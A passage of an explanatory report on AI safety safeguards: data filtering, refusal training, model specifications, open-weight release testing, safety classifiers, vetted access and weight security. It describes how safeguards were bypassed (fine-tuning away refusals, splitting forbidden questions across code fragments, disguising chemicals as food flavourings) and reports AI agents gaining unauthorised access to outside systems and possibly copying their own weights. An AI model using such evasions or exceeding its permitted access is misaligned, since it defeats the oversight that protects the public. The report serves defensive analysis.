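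O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether the effect of filtering training data lasts longer. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions. The filtering targeted the virology and genetic engineering knowledge covered by a public set of exam questions, a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

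The full filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a second look and went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and rejected those that really dealt with the target subject. A harmless article that happened to mention pathogens could still get through.

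Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, 8.42% of the pretraining documents. On a form of the exam that did not let the models compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

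The researchers then attacked their own models by training them further on text about the forbidden subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as the post-training safeguards in the comparison. They also still lacked the forbidden knowledge after further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles, whereas that training quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics. This matters because many companies adapt models to their own business without intending to weaken the safeguards.

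Still, 10,000 steps is not much, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good data to be the main obstacle, since the exam and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

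Filtering also failed when the prompt supplied the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied text, so the two methods complement each other. But no defence, alone or in combination, stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

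Many models can now search the web, so this gap matters. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if dangerous text is easy to find, a person could find it without the model. This is only partly convincing, because a beginner may not understand a technical paper they find, and a model can explain it to them. But a model that knows nothing about a subject may search for it badly, as human beginners do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

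A follow-up paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), examined whether a finer filter would do less damage and whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show truly dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They cut out individual medical tokens rather than whole documents.

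In one study, filtering medical content out of parts of training documents left the largest model as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Discarding whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing power. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models. Restoring the lost medical ability through further training took 13 times as many tokens as it did after a leading unlearning method. However, larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, and the filter slightly reduced knowledge of the related subject of biology.

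OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, suggests that these results may not generalise. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company filtered out hazardous biosecurity text and cut several biology datasets by about half. They found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way.

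| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest filtered model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.8 billion parameters | About 120 billion parameters |
| Material removed | Documents with terms linked to biological threats | Individual medical tokens | Hazardous biosecurity text, and about half of several biology datasets |
| Result on the target subject | Chance level when the model could not compare answers | About chance level on two medical exams | No clear loss against a similar model |

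The most likely explanation is that half of a large biology collection is still enough to learn from. Larger models may also need fewer examples to learn the same fact. If so, a filter that works for a small model would let too much through for a large one. Either way, a provider cannot cite *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that its own filter works, and has to test its own model. If the filter has failed, the only full remedy may be to repeat a very expensive training run.

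Filtering suits some systemic risks much better than others. It is most promising for biological and chemical weapons, where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and most users never need it. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders draw on much the same knowledge, so a model that could not find software flaws could not help to repair them. Filtering offers little against loss of control, because the concern is how a model tends to behave and there is no single body of facts to remove.

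A provider that hosts its model can also benefit from the prompt problem. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive knowledge out of the model and in a separate database, which the model may consult only when working for a trusted user. A trusted vaccine researcher would then get full answers from the same model that serves everyone else without that knowledge.

### Training the model to refuse or answer safely

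Refusal training starts with a collection of requests, some dangerous and some harmless. The developer decides what a good response to each is. For a dangerous request, this may be a refusal or a partial answer, such as one that explains how a disease spreads but leaves out laboratory procedures. The developer then trains the model on examples of good responses, or rewards it for producing them, and tests it on requests it has not seen.

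The last step is necessary because a model trained to refuse some requests can also learn to refuse harmless ones. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse consumers' health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained on data with individual medical tokens removed refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. More precise filtering can therefore make it easier to train a model to refuse only the intended requests.

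Refusal training costs far less to revise than a pretraining run, can cover harms that require no rare knowledge, and leaves the model useful to people with legitimate questions. Its main weakness is that the model keeps the dangerous knowledge. On a test of long answers about creating biological threats, gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused to reply. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to do well in biology, and the copy beat the experts' baseline of roughly 20%. A tester who saw only the released version could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

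Users can get around a model's refusals with jailbreaks, and further training can remove the refusals altogether. In OpenAI's study, such training reduced the refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly 0% while preserving the model's general abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

A refusal also depends on the model recognising that a request is harmful. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss never refused, and o3, a stronger hosted model, refused 0.7% of the time. Most of these tests were hacking puzzles from public competitions, which students and security professionals solve for practice, so a model has little reason to refuse them. But criminals can use the same skills, and when harmful and legitimate requests look alike, a model will refuse very few of either.

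### Writing down how the model should behave

Someone has to decide what a model should refuse, whose instructions take priority and what it should do when it has no rule to follow. OpenAI publishes its decisions in the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company's models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address.

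The new version has five values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, meaning that the model should understand and help people pursue what matters to them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the other four:

- minimising harm, by respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action;
- honesty and transparency about what the model knows, does and is unsure of;
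- human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves;
- care for the circumstances of the people affected, and work they can rely on.

These values can conflict, so the Spec also contains a chain of command. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found this hierarchy and the absolute prohibitions essentially unchanged. Users can explicitly override some principles, while weaker guidelines can also be overridden implicitly by context.

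In one of the Spec's examples, a user wants to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, but it should not substitute its own prediction of regret for the user's decision. A refusal rule could not handle this case, because the request is permissible and the difficulty is how to help.

To train a model towards a specification, a developer turns its principles into example situations. People or other models grade possible responses against the text, and training rewards the responses that fit it best. The developer then tests the model on new situations. The choice of examples matters a great deal, because an easy one teaches a model little about cases where honesty and harm reduction conflict. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers.

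The Spec addresses loss of control, which data filtering and refusals mostly do not. Mowshowitz describes a new section that requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to flag any evidence that they are misaligned or that oversight has been compromised. Models must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task. They should also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. OpenAI had good reason to want such a rule after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But it also moved the duty to control and communicate side effects down to a level that users can override, which Mowshowitz regrets.

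Anthropic's equivalent document, its constitution, puts more weight on the model's character and less on rules for action. Determining whether one approach produces safer behaviour requires evidence of how the models behave, not just a comparison of the two texts.

A specification describes how a model should behave, but it reduces no risk until training changes how the model does behave. OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of its specification and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. A provider that lists a specification among its mitigations should therefore report how often the model follows it, especially under pressure. Publishing the specification also lets outsiders tell whether a company intended a model's bad behaviour or failed to train the behaviour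 it intended.

### Why open-weight models escape other controls

A company that hosts a model can monitor for misuse, ban accounts and filter answers. Someone running a downloaded copy on their own computer can leave out the filter and has no account for the company to ban.

The company also loses the ability to correct a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside testers found the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI took down the official copy, it could not recall the copies people already had.

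The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026, *Global AI Governance Overview*). A signatory of the Code that finds a model's risks unacceptable may have to restrict or withdraw it. Withdrawing open weights after release achieves little, so the developer effectively has to make its final decision before release. It should also allow a larger safety margin, because attackers can apply future improvements in training methods to the same weights.

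Few developers have published evidence that they prepare for this. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open models, one from each of the leading organisations as of October 2025. Six reports mentioned curating training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only gpt-oss came with tests of what happens when someone tampers with the model. None of the reports mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages for safety, or tracing modified copies. A company may do more than it reports, but outsiders cannot credit it for undisclosed measures.

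### Testing the worst version before release

Testing an open-weight model only as released reveals little about its risk, because an attacker can modify it. OpenAI therefore built more dangerous versions of gpt-oss before releasing it, using a procedure that Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI removed the model's refusals, then trained separate copies, which it did not release, to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks.

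According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High threshold of the Preparedness Framework, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. These questions correspond to the absolute and marginal standards of risk, respectively.

The altered model improved substantially in biology. It beat o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High threshold, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored below it on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing.

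The extra training helped less in cybersecurity. Scores on professional hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many linked steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which training on hacking did not fix.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, its internal review body, concluded that the altered model had not reached the High threshold in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

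The study sets a good standard, although its limitations bias the results both for and against release. OpenAI did not give rival open models the same extra training, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But OpenAI used a small training dataset and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss, and restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out might help further. A result just below a threshold would therefore have been a poor reason to release the model.

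A developer that repeated the exercise today could easily get a different answer. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its hosted ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. If that lag held for biology, open models of similar ability would have appeared between January and July 2026. It would then be harder for a new model to pass on absolute risk but easier to pass on marginal risk, because more capable rivals would already be available. Wallace and colleagues foresaw this problem and advised developers of open models to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

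### Releasing in stages

A developer can also delay publishing the model's weights. It might first give a small group access, then offer the model through its own servers, and publish the weights only after watching how people use it. It can also let customers fine-tune the hosted version and see what they try to make it do. If the model proves too dangerous, the developer can still withhold the weights.

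Delaying the release of a model's weights also gives defenders time. A company that maintains widely used software could use the hosted model to find and repair flaws before criminals can run the model unobserved. But attackers can wait for the weights, so a trial period with no observed misuse does not show that the open version will be safe.

Researchers have looked for technical compromises between hosting a model and releasing its weights. A developer could keep some layers on its own servers, but constant communication with those servers slows the model, and attackers may be able to reconstruct small missing parts. The developer could also publish an encrypted model that runs only with the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues report that current methods for doing this handle only tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss has. For now, simply delaying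 the release is more practical.

### Security concerns and the benefits of openness

Open models became a practical security concern in autumn 2026. On 24 November, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

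This is evidence that attackers use open models, but it does not show that closing the weights would have prevented the attacks. Attackers could also get access to models through illegal resellers. The agency said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and gained no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The harm came from greater speed, scale and persistence. These still increase risk, and tests that look only for new abilities could miss that increase.

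Supporters of open weights can point to substantial benefits. Companies can adapt a model to their needs, and control over the technology does not rest with a few firms. Independent researchers can also study a model's internal workings. The release of DeepSeek R1 let them do this with a model close to the frontier, and O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could examine how a lack of knowledge shows up inside a network.

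Not all of these benefits require the most capable model to be open. Much safety research can use a somewhat weaker one, whereas a business choosing between an open and a hosted product may need the best available. The risks also vary by field. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same open model to repair flaws, although attackers may move faster. In biology, one successful attack could kill many people, and being better informed would not make the public immune. A developer should therefore be most reluctant to publish weights that could help with biological weapons. It should base its decision on the most dangerous version of the model it can make, with refusals removed and the documents missing from the training data supplied in the prompt.

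## Controls on who can use the model and for what

A provider that hosts its model can change the controls around it without retraining it. It can also answer the same question differently for a hospital's security team and an anonymous new customer.

### The path of a request

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model for code that exploits a flaw in a water company's control software. The request can meet seven controls, although few customers will meet all of them:

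1. The provider checks the customer's identity and account. It may ask for little more than an email address, or it may want a government identity document and a description of the customer's work.
2. An input classifier, a separate model that labels requests as harmful or harmless, scores the question.
3. The main model responds, and may refuse because of its training.
4. An output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.
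5. Monitoring software looks for patterns across conversations and accounts. Someone might ask about the control software on Monday, the flaw on Wednesday and how to hide an intrusion on Friday, using a different account each time.
6. A person reviews suspicious cases to confirm misuse and clear false alarms.
7. The provider acts on the account, for instance by asking for more documents, suspending access or closing it.

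Classifiers and refusals work within seconds. Monitoring and review may take days and often come too late to stop the first harmful answer, but they can still interrupt a long project. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a beginner making a weapon would need reliable, detailed help with the great majority of the steps, so losing access halfway could be a serious setback.

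Account closures also depend on identity checks. If a banned user can open a new account in a minute, the ban achieves almost nothing.

Some of these controls also work against a model that misbehaves without being asked to. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and monitors the model's full course of action, including its chain of thought, when it is used inside the company.

### Harm missed and legitimate use blocked

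A classifier scores each request or answer, and the provider sets the threshold score at which the system intervenes. The classifier can miss harmful use or flag legitimate use. Moving the threshold makes one of these errors less common and the other more common, so the provider needs a better classifier to reduce both.

Because almost all requests are harmless, even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it catches 0.95 harmful ones on average and flags about 100 harmless ones. The number of false alarms for each true one is

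(99,999 × 0.001) ÷ (1 × 0.95) ≈ 105.

A provider with 10 million requests a day would catch 95 of 100 harmful requests and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, or about 105 for each harmful request caught. Catching all 100 would only lower that ratio to 100, but halving the rate of wrong flags would halve it.

The ratio also depends on who is using the model. The table shows how it varies between groups of users for a classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests. All the numbers are invented.

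| Group | Harmful requests | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 105 |
| All customers, with a more precise classifier | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 53 |
| Accounts with several earlier flags | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Vetted customers | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,053 |

This is why an account's history is useful. A single flag is weak evidence, but a flag on an account that already has several is probably correct. Providers relax their classifiers for vetted customers because, as the last row shows, nearly every block would affect someone with a good reason to ask.

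The 95% figure is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If every new wording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a better than even chance of success after 14 attempts. Closing the account after three flags would cut the chance of any success on that account to 1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 14%. But if legitimate users each made 1,000 requests, the same rule would close about 8% of their accounts by mistake. In practice, these mistakes would be much more common in some professions, such as virology, where legitimate questions look more suspicious. A person should therefore review each case before the provider closes the account.

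A false alarm does less harm when another model answers the request than when the request is refused. Anthropic's public Fable models usually pass flagged requests to a less capable model. A provider that does this can use a stricter classifier.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed figures for one family of classifiers. Sharma and colleagues started with a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution (not the one that describes the model's character). The version for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals.

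A model without refusal training then wrote sample questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers translated and reworded these samples, disguised them with known jailbreaks, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. If a new danger appears, the company can revise the list, generate new samples and retrain the classifiers.

In automated tests, a model guarded by these classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers had held back from training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The paper is better known for more than 3,000 hours of attacks by human testers, who found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most questions in a field. But the testers attacked an earlier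 prototype that refused far more legitimate requests, so no single system in the paper achieved both results.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers later got past this design. Some scattered pieces of a forbidden question through computer code and asked the model to reassemble it, so the input classifier received only fragments that looked harmless. Others got past the output classifier by having the model refer to chemicals as food flavourings, which made its answers look harmless.

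These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a hard science exam, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The difference between the latter two scores suggests that a cleverer disguise might preserve more of the model's ability.

Cunningham and colleagues responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but used 50% more computing power, so they put a classifier that needed less computing power in front of it to flag suspicious exchanges. In the final system, the first stage reads the main model's internal activity, and it passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

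| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempted attacks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Internal monitor, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The refusal figure for the final system comes from a month-long trial in which the system scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in the background.

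The clearest gain is the reduction in compute. The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction relative to the exchange classifier. Relative to the first design, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still enough to turn a substantial overhead into a minor one.

The other gains are less certain. The paper compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older design's rate they would have found about four, so the improvement is probably real but could partly be luck.

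Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also screens biology exchanges in two stages. A fast classifier picks out exchanges on the subject, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines them.

### Monitors that read internal activity

As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

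The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to classify an answer as it appears. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and a probe trained naively would learn to flag those too. The researchers therefore gave more weight in training to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not block an answer.

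On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human testers, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built on a small Claude model, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two worked best together because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. The probe monitors the model's internal computation, so it may detect disguised content that a classifier reading the text would miss.

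A probe is trained to detect one thing that its developers have labelled. Anthropic has developed tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, which could reveal problems nobody thought to label. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that such tools are becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. A provider should therefore treat these tools as an extra check, and its case for safety should still hold if they miss something.

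### When the request does not reveal the purpose

Better classifiers cannot solve every case, because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5, the public model it launched in June 2026, into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant;
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or testing a company's defences by breaking in;
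- low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models or tools can already find;
- benign uses, such as debugging and fixing known flaws.

Professionals do high-risk work every day. Its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and whether the system's owner has given permission, and a classifier can't determine either from the text. Anthropic therefore blocks high-risk requests in Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it trusts. It also blocks many low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

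Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. People could then get help with symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

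Fable 5.1 followed in September, and version 5.2 is now the newest. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its programming tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cyber safeguards. Part of this reduction came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws but not to write exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and scanning compiled programs for flaws still go to weaker models.

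The 60% figure therefore reflects both a more accurate classifier and a more permissive rule. Neither it nor the 85% figure measures how much harmful use gets through. A company that reports fewer false alarms should also report how many harmful requests its new classifier misses on the same set of attacks. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier improved or the company only changed the threshold.

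The principle on innovation in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities, and acknowledges that such methods take more work than a blunt restriction.

### Staged and vetted access

When a provider cannot tell from the text of a request whether the request is legitimate, it can find out more about the person who sent it. Under vetted access, the provider relaxes some safeguards for people who pass a check. Companies often combine vetted access with staged release, in which a small group gets the model first, partly so that defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them.

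Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026, through Project Glasswing. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the programme began with about 50 partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Since June, Anthropic has sold one underlying model under two names. Fable is the public version, and Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users.

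OpenAI similarly limited access to the full capabilities of Astra, which can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The public version reviews and repairs code but refuses to write even a demonstration exploit, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the first testers with full access included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

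Three programmes show what vetting involves:

| | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Security professionals and companies' security teams, with a separate tier for government work | People and organisations doing defensive security work | Life science professionals |
| What they gain | Advanced models for dual-use security work, with fewer restrictions in the highest tiers | Reduced cyber safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos models planned as of September | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards suited to professional research |
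| What they still cannot do | Attack systems without authorisation, or share access with others | Use the models outside defensive work | Get around safeguards in other fields, such as cybersecurity |

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that it later added tiers for people who do more to prove that they are cybersecurity defenders. SecurityBrief US described the programme's expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with the top tiers using GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to accept more security tasks.

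Under OpenAI's published terms for companies, an applicant describes its organisation and intended use, and the person applying shows a government identity document. OpenAI then approves particular user accounts and access keys, which only staff who need them may use. The company must report any suspected misuse of these credentials and pay for third-party claims if someone uses the credentials in breach of the terms. OpenAI can demand more evidence, add restrictions or cut off access without a refund. Members of the government tier may use the model only for approved defensive work, so a contractor cannot use it to protect its own offices.

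These terms rely less on classifiers to block harmful answers and more on contracts and named accounts, which make it easier to trace harm and punish those responsible. The threat of punishment deters an employee with a career to lose much more than it deters a foreign intelligence service.

OpenAI therefore also needs to see what approved users do. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reported that OpenAI may impose extra limits where it can't see how the model is used, for instance if a customer's contract forbids it to keep any data. This is sensible, because the fewer requests a provider blocks in advance, the more it should be able to check afterwards.

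### Weak vetting

An identity check establishes who someone is but gives little evidence of what they intend. It also makes an approved account worth stealing. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it saw in 2026 involved stolen customer credentials.

Unapproved users gained access to Mythos Preview almost as soon as Project Glasswing began. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, members of a Discord group guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits and used a contractor's access. Better vetting of the approved organisations would not have prevented this, because the failure was in enforcing the list of approved users.

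OpenAI says it expects its programme to reduce misuse in combination with other safeguards, not to stop it entirely. That standard is reasonable if the other safeguards remain, but the programme relaxes some of them for approved users. A provider therefore cannot claim the full benefit of both vetting and its ordinary classifiers for these users. It should estimate the risk from approved accounts separately and assume that someone will steal a few of them.

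### Unequal access

A small hospital or a water company in Portugal may need protection as much as an American bank, but it is less likely to get the best tools. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, though it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad. Politics can also affect access to the public models. Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the company was preparing to restore global access to Fable 5 after the US lifted export controls.

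Researchers face similar limits. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered biologists and chemists free credits, but only for its weaker Opus-class models. The company had just enrolled the first participants in its programme for life scientists.

Supporters can reply that the realistic alternative is often to give nobody access, and that a programme can start small and grow. People outside the programme still get a capable model for most work. These points justify a short delay, but a permanent list of favoured companies would need a better defence. OpenAI declined to name the organisations testing Astra, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose them by need or by commercial importance. Publishing the criteria, the number of applications and the share accepted from each country would reveal a good deal without identifying anyone.

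### Monitoring and privacy

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can involve many small tasks across several sessions and accounts. The company could not connect these tasks if it scanned each exchange and deleted it immediately, so it began keeping data for 30 days with Fable 5.

Many businesses objected. Banks, law firms and drug companies have strict rules on who may see their records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that safety monitoring had moved close to potential government visibility.

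In September, Anthropic announced a compromise that lets customers store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of activity for signs of cyberattacks, biological misuse or stolen credentials, and sends any alerts to the customer. The customer's staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before.

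Having each customer hold its own records and receive the alerts works well if the threat is a thief or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch them too. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, since the alerts then go to the people responsible. Anthropic would need some way to act on serious alerts without the customer's cooperation. It may also find it harder to connect activity across customers when their records are held separately.

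Until the new system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without any data retention. By Anthropic's own reasoning, this meant it could not reliably detect misuse spread across those customers' sessions.

The arrangement also does little for ordinary users. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out that the design reflects feedback from a self-selected group of large buyers. A person who asks about an illness or a legal problem has no private cloud to keep the records in. Short retention periods, strict limits on who may read flagged conversations and public reporting of government requests would protect such people better.

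### Protecting the weights

All these controls depend on keeping the model's weights on the provider's servers. Theft of the weights has much the same effect as an open-weight release, except that defenders get no copy and the provider may not know it has happened.

The Code's benchmark attacker for the security mitigations in Commitment 6 is a team of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This describes a serious criminal group, but a state could spend far more. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A provider whose model could help such a programme should prepare for a stronger attacker than the benchmark.

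Before releasing Astra, OpenAI isolated its development systems more strictly and encrypted checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. A thief could use a checkpoint too, and early checkpoints may not yet have been trained to refuse any requests. Outside evaluators can also be a weak point, and OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to partners who run its riskier tests.

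The threat can also come from the model. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A model that can break into other people's computers might also be able to copy its own weights out of the provider's systems, so the provider has to limit what its own agents can access.

An attacker can also copy much of what a model can do without access to its weights. In distillation, someone collects a large number of a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Anthropic says that attackers do this with thousands of fake accounts, and that the copies may lack adequate safeguards. A known way to extract a model's reasoning is to edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of that reasoning. Anthropic blocked this for new API users with Fable 5.1. Identity checks and monitoring across accounts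 therefore help to protect the model as well as the people it could harm.

The Code's exemption for models weaker than one that anyone can already download makes sense if the downloadable model is at least as capable at every dangerous task. But the exempted model could be weaker overall and still be better at virology. Before relying on the exemption, a provider should compare the two models in each field where it has identified a systemic risk.

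## Responsibilities and decisions inside the company

Filters, refusals and vetted access all depend on people's decisions, such as where to set the score at which a classifier blocks an answer, whether to delay a launch after a worrying test result, and whether to approve the budget for reviewing flagged accounts. Commitment 8 of the Code covers who is responsible for these decisions, what resources they get, and whether other staff can challenge them.

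### How an organisation's structure can lower risk

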